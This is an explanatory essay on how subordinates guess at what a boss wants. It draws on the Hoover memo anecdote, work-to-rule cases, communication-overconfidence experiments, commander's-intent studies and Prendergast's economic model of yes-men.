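# Delegating critical decisions to people who act on what they guess the boss wanted

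## Requests, intentions and guesses

Delegation means handing a task or a decision to somebody else. In economics, the principal is the person or body that wants something done, and the agent is whoever does it. In an office these are the boss and the subordinate, though an agent can also be software that works through a task by itself. An instruction nearly always leaves out some of what the principal wants, so the agent has to guess the rest. Even a loyal, hard-working subordinate can therefore deliver something the boss did not ask for or intend.

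The best-known story about such a guess concerns J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI and its forerunner from 1924 until his death in 1972. Hoover wrote comments in the margins of memos and liked the margins wide. He supposedly wrote "Watch the borders!" on one memo to complain about the width of its margins, and agents were then "reportedly" sent to the frontiers with Mexico and Canada, according to The Economist, in *What Hoover's FBI reveals about minions, mistaken orders*.

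How much of this happened is doubtful. *Watch the Borders!*, from Snopes, compares the popular version with a milder one from Cartha DeLoach, Hoover's assistant from 1965 to 1970. In DeLoach's version, telephones rang all over the building and people asked each other what was going on in Mexico or Canada. Somebody suggested asking Hoover, but "no one wanted to show his ignorance", so they called Customs, who knew nothing either. Several days later, a supervisor looked at the memo again and noticed its narrow margins.

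Snopes got the version with hundreds of agents at the border from someone whose college roommate claimed to have heard it in a lecture by G. Gordon Liddy, the Watergate conspirator. The story has kept growing. Farrar's version in *Watch the Borders*, a story on a website for preachers, has six weeks of difficult road crossings and a new culprit, a supply officer who had shrunk the memo paper to save money. *The Hoover Legacy 40 Years After Part 5* (2012), an admiring retrospective, mentions only a brief "flurry of concern". Snopes leaves open whether any of it is true, so the story should serve as an illustration, not as evidence. DeLoach's version is the one worth keeping, partly because it makes the mistake easier to understand. In his version the memo was about internal security, so "borders" could very well have meant the country's borders.

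### From the wish to the report

In DeLoach's version, Hoover's *intended goal* was memos with room for his pen, but his *stated request* was three words long. The *guessed goal*, what his staff believed he wanted, was some kind of alertness about Mexico and Canada. They *delivered* a round of phone calls. As far as DeLoach's account goes, they *reported back* nothing to Hoover, although one question would have cleared the matter up. The Economist suggests that keeping quiet may have been rational, since Hoover bore grudges and once fired someone for playing with a yo-yo.

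Most requests are more ordinary than this. Suppose the director of a small museum writes to an assistant, "Please cut the donor list down to active people before Thursday's mailing." She wants to save postage and stop sending letters to people who have died. She would also want the old records kept, because the auditors ask for them, but she doesn't think of that as she writes.

The director has never decided whether a volunteer who gives time but no money is "active", so she has no intention on that point for anyone to guess. Her wording can also be unclear. "Cut the list down" might mean deleting names or making a shorter copy, and she doesn't notice the ambiguity because she knows which one she means.

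The assistant now has to work out what the director wants. He remembers that she complained last month that the donor database was slow, and he reasonably but wrongly concludes that she wants it smaller. So he deletes every donor who hasn't given in two years. His formula also deletes every donor whose gift date is blank, including a few who gave last week. This second mistake is an ordinary slip, and he could have made it even if he had understood the director's wishes perfectly.

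Finally he reports, "Done, 1,100 names, ready for Thursday." Every word is true. The director takes "done" to mean that he did what she had in mind, because she knows only her own version of the request. Nothing in the message would lead her to ask about the deleted records.

Errors along this chain can also cancel out. An assistant who had once sat through an audit would have read the same careless sentence and kept the old records without thinking about it. People constantly correct each other's bad instructions this way, and nobody notices because the boss gets what she wanted. How often they succeed has to be measured, because the people involved are poor judges of it. This is awkward for the director, who sees the same message on her screen whether the assistant guessed well or badly.

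### Four ways to respond

Scholars have studied small requests of this kind less than statutes and contracts. The legal scholar Kent Greenawalt remarked in *From the Bottom Up* that few people had compared informal instructions with legal rules. He assumed that informal instructions can show what standards people apply when they carry out an instruction. The museum assistant has four broad choices.

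The agent can comply literally. The director wrote "cut the list down", so he cuts it down and leaves any consequences for the audit to her. Despite its bad reputation, literal compliance is the right response when the principal chose the words carefully and knows more than the agent does, as when a doctor prescribes a dose for a nurse to give.

He can interpret the request in good faith, which means choosing the possible meaning of her words that best serves the purpose he thinks she has. Here, he would make a filtered copy for the mailing and leave the full list alone.

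The assistant can substitute, which means replacing the director's request with his own version without telling her. Suppose he decides that her real concern is to show the trustees a high response rate, so he drops everyone who gives less than £50 and again reports "done". She asked for active donors, and that includes small ones. It would still be substitution if he had no theory about what she wanted and simply thought small donors weren't worth writing to.

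Or he can disagree openly. He replies that lapsed donors are exactly the people a museum should write to, and leaves the decision to her.

The line between interpreting a request and replacing it is blurry, and honest people will draw it in different places. It helps to ask whether the words could mean what the agent took them to mean, and whether the principal knows which meaning he chose. If the assistant drops the small donors and mentions it in his note, the director can put them back, but otherwise she finds out when a loyal £20-a-year member calls to ask why she was left out.

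Substitution differs from shirking, though the two are easy to confuse. A shirker wants to do less work and knows that the result falls short of the request, whereas someone who substitutes may work harder than the request required and may believe that the boss will be pleased. The assistant who dropped the small donors, for example, was at his desk all day and finished early. The usual remedies for shirking, such as checking hours or paying for output, therefore do little to prevent substitution.

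Malicious compliance is closer to the reverse of substitution. The malicious complier follows the words of a request exactly, knowing that doing so will defeat its purpose. For example, an assistant with a grudge, who knows about the auditors, deletes the records because the director's sentence allows it. He has to guess her goal correctly in order to wreck it, whereas the substituting assistant sets aside her stated request to pursue a goal that he may have guessed wrong.

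### Why some guessing always remains

Writing better instructions helps up to a point, but employment exists largely because people can't write the instructions in advance. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), the economist Herbert Simon distinguished employment contracts from sales contracts and worked out when it is rational to prefer employment. In a sales contract the parties fix the job and the price beforehand, whereas in an employment contract the worker accepts a wage and agrees to let the employer choose the job later, within limits.

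Suppose an employer will need either task A or task B next month, with even odds, and can't yet tell which. The task she needs will be worth £100 to her and the other £20. The effort costs the worker £40 for A and £44 for B. If they sign a contract for A today, A will be worth £60 to her on average, which leaves £20 for the two of them to share after the worker's £40. If she hires him and chooses the task later, she gets £100 either way at an average cost of £42, which leaves £58 to share.

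Now suppose B is dangerous, and doing it would cost the worker the equivalent of £150. The average cost rises to £95, the gain shrinks to £5, and both sides do better by leaving B outside the employer's authority. Simon called the set of jobs a worker will take orders about the "area of acceptance", in a passage Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole quote in *Formal and Real Authority*.

The arrangement is useful because it leaves the details of the job open, but a busy person has to specify them later, in hurried one-line messages. The economists Baudry and Tinel, writing on authority inside firms, find in the work of Simon and his successors an implicit commitment by the employee to accept the employer's authority voluntarily. That commitment settles whether the employee will obey, but not what the orders mean.

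Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management in the 1930s, approached authority from the subordinate's side. The Business Professor's *Acceptance Theory of Authority* explains his view that subordinates refuse some orders, hesitate over others, and carry out the rest because those orders fall within their "zone of indifference", the range in which they don't much mind what the boss asks for. Barnard also listed conditions for accepting any order, including that the subordinate can interpret it and believes it fits the organisation's objectives.

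That second condition already requires a guess, because nobody can judge whether an order fits the objectives without some idea of what they are. The zone of indifference can also hide misunderstandings, because people follow a garbled order without question if it sounds routine. An outrageous order would provoke questions that might expose the mistake. Checking on the Mexican border, for example, was a normal thing for an FBI director to want.

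In a work-to-rule, a trade union tactic, staff stay at work but do only what the rules require, which shows what happens when people stop filling the gaps in those rules. James C. Scott, a political scientist, gives examples in *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012). When Paris taxi drivers had a grievance against the city, they would all start obeying the whole traffic code at the same time, and traffic would stop. Workers at Caterpillar went back to the engineers' official procedures and abandoned the quicker methods they had worked out on the job. Scott also describes an East German factory whose two most indispensable employees did not appear on the organisational chart. One improvised repairs and spare parts, and the other hoarded soap powder and good wine to barter for supplies the plan had failed to provide. Scott concludes that work gets done only through "informal understandings and improvisations"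 outside the rules.

In a less clear-cut recent case, unionised staff at Korail, South Korea's rail operator, began a work-to-rule on 26 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Unionized rail workers launch work-to-rule campaign, 4 train services canceled*, 2026). Drivers would no longer speed up to recover lost time, and staff would answer complaints by the manual. By 5 p.m. Korail had cancelled four regular trains, and 235 Seoul subway trains had run at least 20 minutes late, though no high-speed train had. A train to the southern city of Yeosu was delayed for more than an hour and never left, so 431 passengers had to turn back.

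The staff were also refusing overtime, so some of the disruption came from a shortage of people, which the union wanted to demonstrate. And strikers pick the rules that disrupt work most, so a work-to-rule probably exaggerates how much disruption honest literal obedience would cause. Still, the Korean union says its members' goodwill had included working alone in dangerous places, which helped keep the trains punctual. Employees who fill the gaps in their employer's instructions may be quietly taking risks that the employer's own rules forbid.

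Johnson (2011), in *Do Strikes and Work-to-Rule Campaigns Change Elementary School Assessment Results?*, found that over 10 percent of Ontario schools had work-to-rule campaigns between 1998/99 and 2003/04, while about 5 percent had strikes. During the campaigns, teachers withdrew "many school activities normally carried out by teachers".

Some jobs have too few rules for a work-to-rule to be effective. An Irish academic who blogs as telescoper explained in *Working to Rule?* (2026) that the university lecturers' union had stayed out of one because academic contracts say so little about hours or duties. The same post includes an example of an unclear instruction. The university's head of human resources asked all staff to reply by "close of business". The blogger, who rarely leaves the office before 6.30, asked when that was and was told 5 p.m., when the university has lectures every day.

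Asking that question took one email, but asking about every phrase in every message would take all day. If the boss tried to settle every point in the instructions, writing them would take about as long as doing the job. Delegation saves time only if the agent fills in most of the gaps without asking.

### When a wrong guess matters most

Acting on a guess about what the boss wanted is fine for most work. A decision is mission-critical when a mistake would cause large losses, be hard to reverse, and be discovered late. Each case so far lacks at least one of these features. Hoover's staff took days to find their mistake, but in DeLoach's version it led only to some phone calls. The Korean passengers knew the same day that their train wasn't coming, and Korail promised compensation. The museum may never recover its deleted records, and may not notice they are missing until the next audit, but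 it will survive the loss.

Suppose the head of pharmacy at a hospital asks a programmer to stop the dosing alarms going off so often. She means the duplicates, where one prescription sets off the same alarm four times. He thinks the alarms are too sensitive, so he raises the threshold for all of them and reports that alarms are down 60 percent. She is delighted and doesn't notice the misunderstanding, because removing the duplicates might have produced the same figure. Patients could receive dangerous doses for months before anyone connected the harm with the change, since everyone remembers it as a success.

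A rough formula shows how these features compound. Let *p* be the chance that the agent guesses wrong, *h* the harm a wrong guess does each week, *t* the number of weeks before anyone notices, and *r* the share of the harm that people can later undo. The expected loss is then *p* × *h* × *t* × (1 − *r*). Halving the time to discovery reduces this loss as much as halving the chance of a wrong guess, and it may be much easier. The formula assumes that the harm is the same every week, but in practice a single week can account for most of it.

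The head of pharmacy can roughly estimate *h* and *r* from what she knows about drugs and patients. Her experience is a much worse guide to *p*, because whenever someone guessed wrong but told her the task was "done", she remembered the guess as correct.

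## How often subordinates read an intention correctly

Psychologists and military researchers have tried to measure how often people misread an intention by recording what one person meant before another tries to guess it. Most of their results are discouraging, although several of the tasks were harder than those people face at work.

### Senders think they are clearer than they are

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. The tappers predicted that listeners would recognise half the songs, according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*. The listeners recognised three out of 120. Tappers hear the tune in their heads and forget that listeners hear only the knocking. Psychologists call this difficulty in setting aside what one knows the "curse of knowledge".

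Newton's study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It never appeared in a journal, direct replications are hard to find, and knocking on a desk is unlike the way people give instructions. FORRT's *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in an index of replications, records one failed attempt to repeat a related 2007 experiment by Susan Birch and Paul Bloom. But that experiment studied how people reason about somebody else's false beliefs, which is quite different from sending a message.

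In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had speakers read aloud sentences with two meanings, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", and try to convey one of them. The speakers knew that the sentences were ambiguous. They believed that listeners had understood them 72 percent of the time, the Chicago Maroon reported. The listeners were right 61 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

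*Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, a University of Chicago news report by Schonwald, states that when speakers thought they had been understood, they were wrong in 46 percent of cases. That doesn't fit the other numbers. They do fit if 46 percent is the share of misunderstandings that the speakers failed to notice, and if 12 percent, another figure in the report, is the share of successes that they took for failures. The speakers would then have felt understood in 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88, or 72 percent, of cases, and been wrong in about a quarter of those. They would still have missed nearly half of the misunderstandings.

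The curse of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Keysar and Henly also played recordings of the sentences to people who knew the intended meaning but took no part in the exchange, and these people did not systematically overrate how well the speakers got their meaning across. *Listeners influence speakers' perceived communication effectiveness* (Fay, Page and Serfaty, 2010) found that speakers overrated themselves when a listener was present but not when they read the sentences with no listener. Addressing another person seems to make speakers more confident that they were understood.

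Email gives readers few clues to the sender's intention. In experiments that Justin Kruger and colleagues published in 2005, people sent each other sincere and sarcastic statements. Senders expected readers to tell which was which about 78 percent of the time, but readers managed 56 percent, barely better than chance. Senders who recorded their voices instead were about as confident, and their listeners were right 73 percent of the time. Someone writing a sarcastic email hears the sarcasm in their head while typing, so they can overestimate how clear it will be to the reader.

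*The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (Lau et al., 2022), the best replication, registered its method in advance and tested 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers with phrases that each had four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a surprise party, annoyance at a late arrival, or plain interest. Listeners picked the right meaning 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Speakers thought listeners had been right 70 percent of the time, and listeners thought they had been right 85 percent of the time.

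The receivers were worse than the senders at judging whether the message had got through, which makes a confused subordinate less likely to ask. In 61 percent of cases both people believed it had got through, and in about half of those they were wrong. The museum director and her assistant were in this position after he wrote "done".

Lau and colleagues then played the same recordings to Americans who knew no Chinese but were given the phrases and their possible meanings in English. They got 35 percent right and thought they had got 65. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) tested whether a little knowledge helps. Italians who had never learned Spanish listened to Spanish speakers, with a written translation of each sentence. They identified the intended meaning 40 percent of the time and believed they had done so 80 percent of the time. Other Italians heard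 a Chinese dialect and got 26 percent right, no better than chance, but believed they had got 54. Accuracy was about 14 points higher for Spanish than for Chinese, while the listeners' estimates of their accuracy were about 26 points higher. Native Spanish speakers got 42 percent right, hardly more than the Italians who heard Spanish, and thought they had got 89.

These accuracy figures shouldn't be applied to an office. The experimenters assigned the meanings at random, so context was useless, whereas the museum assistant knew that there was a mailing on Thursday. The listeners also couldn't ask questions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people generally tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks, partly because a low score leaves more room to guess too high. The overconfidence is probably more likely than the accuracy to be similar in an office, at least for one-way messages such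 as emails and notes, where Lau and colleagues think their results apply directly.

People can correct misunderstandings in conversation, but they don't always do so. Lau and colleagues describe a 2010 study of hospital interns who handed over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of the patients, the incoming intern missed the item that the departing intern considered most important, yet the interns rated the handovers as good.

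### Sixteen company commanders

Armies have reason to study this problem because battles depart from the orders written before them. Commanders therefore add a statement of *commander's intent*, a short account of the operation's purpose and desired end, to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The statement is a central tool of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them choose how.

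In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who worked on the problem with the cognitive engineer David Woods, tested whether commanders' statements of intent worked. Four active-duty battalions took part: two tank battalions, a mechanised infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them to the battalion commander. They believed they were practising how to write orders.

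Shattuck then gave each company commander two situation reports in which events departed from the plan. In one, the company could not carry out its assigned task but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, it had finished its task with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the statement of intent contained enough to guide the decision in both cases. The battalion commanders had already described how they expected each subordinate to respond. They then saw the actual decisions and judged whether they matched.

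The 16 officers had two reports each, which made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 of these as matches, or 53 percent. Shattuck rejected six of the 17. In three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In the other three, the two answers were substantially different, but the battalion commander had accepted the company commander's answer because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches out of 32, or 34 percent.

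Keith Stewart, who reviewed eight studies of this kind in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley (2008), *Command Intent*, thinks the 34 percent figure may be too harsh. As he reads the study, the battalion commanders judged whether a subordinate's answer matched their own, not whether it fell within their intent. If a commander would have sent a company round the north side of a hill to protect a road, a captain who went round the south side and protected it just as well would count as a mismatch, despite having understood the purpose. Some of the 15 failures may have been of this kind, and the three lenient verdicts may be cases where commanders recognised a good answer they hadn't thought of.

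The three lucky guesses shouldn't count, because an officer who reaches the right result by misreading the map can't expect the same luck next time. Leaving them out of the successes but keeping the lenient ones gives 14 out of 32, or 44 percent. That is probably the fairest single figure, though nobody knows how many of the 15 failures belong with the 14.

The officers who matched their commander began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving. The other officers generally did not mention the statement of intent.

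Not all of their failures came from misreading the boss. One officer decided to move his company when there wasn't time, so the enemy would have attacked it from the side on the way. He could have made that mistake even if he had understood the intent perfectly. A few officers would not act without more information. Some had facts about enemy units but didn't include them in their picture of the battle, and others kept to their assigned task after an event nearby had put the larger purpose at risk. In some cases the two ranks disagreed about what a standard military term such as "delay" meant. The study therefore measured understanding and tactical skill together, and a battalion commander who wanted better matches might have needed to teach tactics as much as to write more clearly.

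The sample is very small. If the 32 episodes were independent, a standard 95 percent interval would run from about 36 to 69 percent around the 53 percent figure, and from about 20 to 52 percent around the 34 percent figure. They weren't independent, since each officer supplied two of them and only four people did the judging, so the true uncertainty is greater. The study also has no baseline for how often two battalion commanders would disagree about the same order. They might have disagreed fairly often, and it is hard to blame a subordinate for that kind of disagreement. Because Shattuck wrote his situation reports to make the plan no longer fit, his figures describe days when the captains had to guess, rather than ordinary days when they could have followed the plan.

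Subordinates did somewhat better in Multinational Experiment 3, a later planning exercise with staff in several countries. The commander, a US Marine major-general, chose 24 statements over four days, and the staff marked each one as true or false to his intent. In one analysis in Stewart's review, they were right 70 percent of the time. Guessing would get about half of such questions right, so they would score 70 percent if they knew the answer 40 percent of the time and guessed the rest. That 40 percent is a crude estimate, but it is surprisingly close to Shattuck's results.

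### What the statement leaves out

If the successful captains used the statement of intent, its quality should matter. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies decisions under pressure, collected 97 of these statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between about 76 and 200. The US Army's 1993 field manual called for concise statements, on the grounds that a long narrative of how the commander sees the fight tends to inhibit initiative.

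Leaving out the reason for a task is a bigger problem than length. Shattuck describes a brigade commander at the Army's desert training centre who took pride in his intent statements. One of them was long and consisted mostly of instructions for each unit, so a subordinate who couldn't carry out those instructions had little else to guide them. Later in the exercise, a battalion commander asked him to clarify a mission. The brigade commander answered, with some irritation, that if the battalion got this wrong, another task force would not get through. That answer was probably the better statement of intent, because it gave the reason for the task and would have stayed useful if the plan had collapsed. *Short Bursts*, a Canadian article, similarly complains that many statements in Canada's army merely restate the mission or pile up adjectives.

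Commanders also seldom write down what they want to avoid. Klein found such "anti-goals" in only five of 35 US Army statements, according to Stewart. The museum director made the same omission when she didn't mention keeping the old records. In Multinational Experiment 3, the staff groups differed in how well they recognised what the commander didn't want, but very little in how well they recognised what he wanted. Stewart suggests that knowing what a commander doesn't want depends more on the unspoken part of the intention, because commanders concentrate on their aims when they write orders.

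Leaders can put some of their unspoken intent into words. Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, had people rank possible courses of action in a simulated policing task and measured how closely the rankings agreed. Agreement improved when the leader's values were explicit. Ranking is a more lenient test than Shattuck's, because a subordinate who puts the boss's second choice first is marked down only slightly. It is also a more sensible test for many jobs.

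### Two levels down

The 1993 manual requires subordinates two levels below the commander to understand the intent. A brigade commander's purpose should therefore reach the company commanders, with a battalion commander in between. If each officer reads the one above correctly with probability *q*, and mistakes at the two levels are independent, the chance that both get it right is *q*².

A purpose that has to pass through two readers would arrive intact about 28% of the time by the battalion commanders' own verdicts (0.53 × 0.53), and about 12% of the time by Shattuck's stricter count (0.34 × 0.34).

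Independence is a strong assumption, and it probably makes the result too pessimistic, because some orders are clear to everyone and others to nobody. If half of all orders were clear enough for each reader to succeed 90 percent of the time, and the other half so unclear that each succeeded 16 percent of the time, each reader's average would still be 53 percent. But both readers would succeed in (0.81 + 0.03) ÷ 2 of cases, or about 42 percent.

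The manual's requirement can also shorten the chain. A company commander who reads the brigade's statement directly doesn't depend entirely on the battalion's interpretation, and may notice if the two orders conflict. The calculation applies in full only when each level passes down its own version and nobody below sees the original. Many civilian organisations work like this. A manager turns a director's wish into a target, and someone below turns the target into a task.

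Asking several subordinates what they think the boss wants does little to prevent a misreading. In an Australian Army experiment in 2000, Peter Murphy had brigade commanders and their subordinates rank four possible reactions to a short scenario. In one case, Stewart recounts, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another, but their superior disagreed with all of them.

### Whether it helps to know the boss

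Shattuck found no link between how long company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders, which ranged from one week to 21 months, and how well they guessed what their commanders wanted. But his sample of 16 officers was too small to reliably detect a modest link. In a sample that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the result rules out little except a very strong effect.

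In a laboratory experiment reported in *The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010), two people sat on either side of a grid of objects, some of which were hidden from the person giving instructions. When that person said "move the mouse", the follower might see a computer mouse, visible to both, and a toy mouse that the speaker could not see and so could not mean. Followers looked at the wrong object about equally often with a friend or a stranger, but they picked it up and moved it in 24 percent of trials with a friend, against 15 percent with a stranger. They also corrected themselves faster with a stranger.

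The same researchers used the four-meanings game with married couples, who had been together for more than 14 years on average. Speakers expected their spouses to understand them better than strangers would, and the spouses were more confident than the strangers that they had understood, but their accuracy was statistically no different. There were only 24 couples, and partners did have a slight advantage in a similar test with student couples, so closeness may help a little. It helped much less than people expected, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy. *Familiarity breeds overconfidence* (2021) builds on this pattern to examine why people expect so much of those they know.

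A good objection to applying this to a boss and an assistant is that the couples in the game could not use what they knew about each other, because the meanings were picked at random. A wife may know that her husband always wants the window open when he complains about the heat, but that doesn't help if an experimenter has told him to mean something else. Savitsky and colleagues accept that people who share a narrow field, such as a chef and a sous-chef, may communicate better within it. They expect problems when such people deal with something unfamiliar and assume they still understand each other as well.

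Research on *moqi*, a Chinese word for an unspoken understanding of another person's expectations and intentions, is more encouraging. Hui Liao and three co-authors introduced the idea to management research in *Unspoken yet Understood* (2017). They developed a questionnaire that measures moqi from the subordinate's side, then followed employees over three rounds of data collection. Subordinates who attained moqi performed their tasks better and received more rewards, according to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Liao works.

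This doesn't contradict Shattuck, because the two projects measured different things. Shattuck compared a subordinate's decision with the answer the boss had already given. The moqi questionnaire records how well subordinates think they understand the boss, and the couples in the four-meanings game show how wrong such a belief can be. A good score could reflect real understanding, or it could reflect a comfortable relationship with a supervisor who hands out good assignments and rewards, and have little to do with guessing what the boss wants.

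Perhaps the most useful finding from that research is that the subordinates who are best at acquiring moqi seek feedback from their supervisors, both by asking openly and by watching for hints. So some of this "unspoken" understanding comes from explicit conversation. That would help explain why serving together longer can make no difference, since a captain could spend 21 months under a commander without ever hearing that he had guessed wrong.

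The right kind of contact with the commander does seem to help. In Multinational Experiment 3, the groups closest to him in the organisation judged his intent better than the others did, and, unusually, the best group was also the most confident. Stewart suggests they may have had more or better contact with the commander and his immediate staff. Staff in countries where English was not the main language did worse at the same task but were no less confident. Better equipment seems to be no substitute for contact. In a US–Singaporean experiment that Stewart also reviews, teams with more sophisticated command software scored lower on a similar test than teams with basic tools.

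In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) put 166 soldiers into 49 small teams, some of them existing units and some formed that day, and had each leader talk the team through two invented situations. The leader asked "what if" questions, heard what each subordinate would do and why, and explained which answers fitted his intent. After 45 to 75 minutes, the subordinates' answers to a questionnaire were closer to the leader's than before. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering similar questions twice. It also did not measure whether the teams later made better decisions in the field.

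*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports an experiment in which people worked with an AI teammate in a computer game. Sharing beliefs about each other's goals made the collaboration feel better to the participants but did not improve their performance.

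## Why a sensible subordinate leans towards the boss's opinion

The company commanders and married couples in the studies above were trying to work out what somebody meant. People at work also guess at the boss's opinions when the boss has asked for something else, such as a forecast or a price. A yes-man is a subordinate who shifts a report or decision towards what he thinks the boss believes. An ordinary bonus can turn people into yes-men even when the boss isn't vain and the staff aren't timid.

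In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Canice Prendergast (1993) studied firms where a supervisor's subjective judgement decides a worker's pay. Prendergast found that these workers have a reason to conform to the supervisor's opinion, and that this reason comes from the firm's own need to make them work hard.

### Paying for effort and getting agreement

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, sets out the model. A boss needs to know some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his answer. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn more about the number, she can check his answer only against her own estimate, so she pays him more the closer his answer is to it.

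Paying a subordinate more when his answer is closer to his boss's own estimate does encourage him to work. Her estimate is somewhere near the truth, so a careful answer will usually be closer to it than a careless one. But he can also raise his pay by finding out what she thinks. The time he spends on that is wasted from her point of view, because she already knows her own opinion.

This simplified example uses invented numbers, not Prendergast's. Suppose the museum director wants to know which ticket price would raise the most money from a new exhibition. The museum will try only one price, so nobody will find out whether another would have done better. The prior is flat, meaning that before anyone investigates, every price seems equally likely to be the best.

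Her assistant studies similar exhibitions and arrives at £10. His error variance, the average squared error, is 1, so he is typically wrong by about £1. The director has her own impression, with an error variance of 4. She hasn't told him, but he guesses from her remarks that it is £20, and his guess has an error variance of 5. All these errors are independent. His bonus shrinks with the square of the gap between his report and her figure.

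The best way to combine two such measurements is to weight each by one divided by its error variance. As a prediction of the director's figure, the assistant's research has an error variance of 1 + 4 = 5, because his figure and hers can both be wrong. His guess at her figure also has an error variance of 5, so the two get equal weight, and the report that pays best is 0.5 × £10 + 0.5 × £20 = £15.

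As a prediction of the right price, his research has an error variance of only 1. His guess at the boss's impression has an error variance of 4 + 5 = 9, because it combines the error in the impression with the error in guessing it. The research now gets a weight of 0.9 and the guess 0.1, so the best estimate of the right price is 0.9 × £10 + 0.1 × £20 = £11.

So the assistant has an honest reason to move £1 towards the director, since her opinion is evidence too, and he moves the other £4 for the bonus. If he loses £10 of bonus for every squared pound of gap, reporting £11 instead of £15 would cost him £160 on average. (A gap of £10 between his research and his guess is much larger than errors of this size would normally produce. It keeps the arithmetic easy, and the weights would be the same for any gap.)

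The better he knows her mind, the worse his report becomes:

| Error variance of his guess at her figure | Weight on the guess in his report | Report that pays best | Best estimate of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has no idea | 0 | £10.00 | £10.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | £12.00 | £10.40 |
| 5 | 0.50 | £15.00 | £11.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 | £18.33 | £11.67 |
| 0 (he knows it exactly) | 1 | £20.00 | £12.00 |

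In the last row, he reports the director's own £20 back to her. She may take it as confirmation, although it contains nothing from his research.

Making the assistant more competent doesn't solve this. Even if perfect research showed that £10 was right, he would report about £14.40, because he is paid to match the boss's figure, which might be wrong. Agreement with the boss doesn't prove flattery either. If his research were poor, with an error variance of 9, his honest best estimate would be £15, the same figure that the better researcher reported because he was paid to match the boss.

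A shrewd director could undo some of the damage. If she knew all the error variances, she could double his report and subtract her own figure, which would leave his research finding plus the error in his guess about her. Combining this with her own impression would give her an estimate with an error variance of 2.4, compared with 4 without the assistant and 0.8 if he had reported only his research. Even after she corrects for his lean towards her opinion, his report reduces her error variance by only half as much as an honest one would.

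### What the firm can do about it

Prendergast concludes that, to keep its workers honest, a firm may do best to give up incentive pay. This result holds even for workers who don't mind risk, whereas economists usually explain weak performance pay by saying that workers dislike risking their income.

In the ticket example, halving the bonus doesn't change the assistant's report, because £15 still pays him the most. A smaller bonus helps only if he has some other reason to report a lower figure. Suppose he dislikes misleading people, and his discomfort grows with the square of the distance between his report and £11. If his conscience and his bonus count equally, he reports £13. If the director then cuts the bonus to a third of its original size, he reports £12. With no bonus at all he reports £11, but then he has no financial reason to do the research properly.

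Prendergast also finds that conformity is likely to make decision-making more centralised, and the example suggests why. An honest assistant reduces the director's error variance by 3.2, and a conforming one reduces it by 1.6. If consulting an assistant is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance by at least 2, she will consult the honest one but set the price herself if she has only the conforming one.

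Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms have to choose between effort and honesty. They show that "integrity contracts" can make the worker both exert effort and report truthfully. In the ticket example, a similar contract might have the director ask for both the assistant's research figure and his guess at her view, work out the £15 herself, and base his bonus on that. He would no longer gain by shading his research towards her view, because she would make that adjustment herself.

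It is a clever answer, but it is hard for both people to carry out. The assistant would lose nothing by reporting £12 and £18 instead, so the arrangement depends on his honesty. The director has to know how accurate each of his figures is. The assistant also has to admit in writing that he has been guessing at what she wants to hear, which few people would be happy to do.

A simpler remedy is for the boss to keep her opinion to herself. In the model, a boss who reveals her estimate before the employee starts work can no longer encourage any effort, because he can just repeat it. If she has several employees, she can also compare their reports, but she should stop them from talking to each other, or they will try to match each other's reports instead of the truth.

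*Why Yes Men* points out that bosses with yes-men typically make their opinions clear and encourage their staff to talk to each other. One explanation in the post is that they want to display dominance. Another is that they have bosses too, who judge them the same way, so a manager whose staff disagree with her looks foolish to the people above. The post gives no data for either explanation. One reader replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where they had worked.

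The idea that supervision from above can make things worse has some support in theory. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider firms whose supervisors favour particular workers. Such a firm could monitor the supervisors' decisions directly, but that creates other problems, including yes-men. Prendergast and Topel argue that firms will instead make pay less sensitive to performance, tie wages to jobs, and follow bureaucratic procedures that they know will sometimes reward the wrong person.

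### Promotions and persuasion

Employees may want to please the boss to win a promotion as well as a bonus. *Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2007) models employees who gather information, make an investment decision and compete for promotion. When the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and little information arrives later, competition can make employees choose investments that fit her preconceptions too closely.

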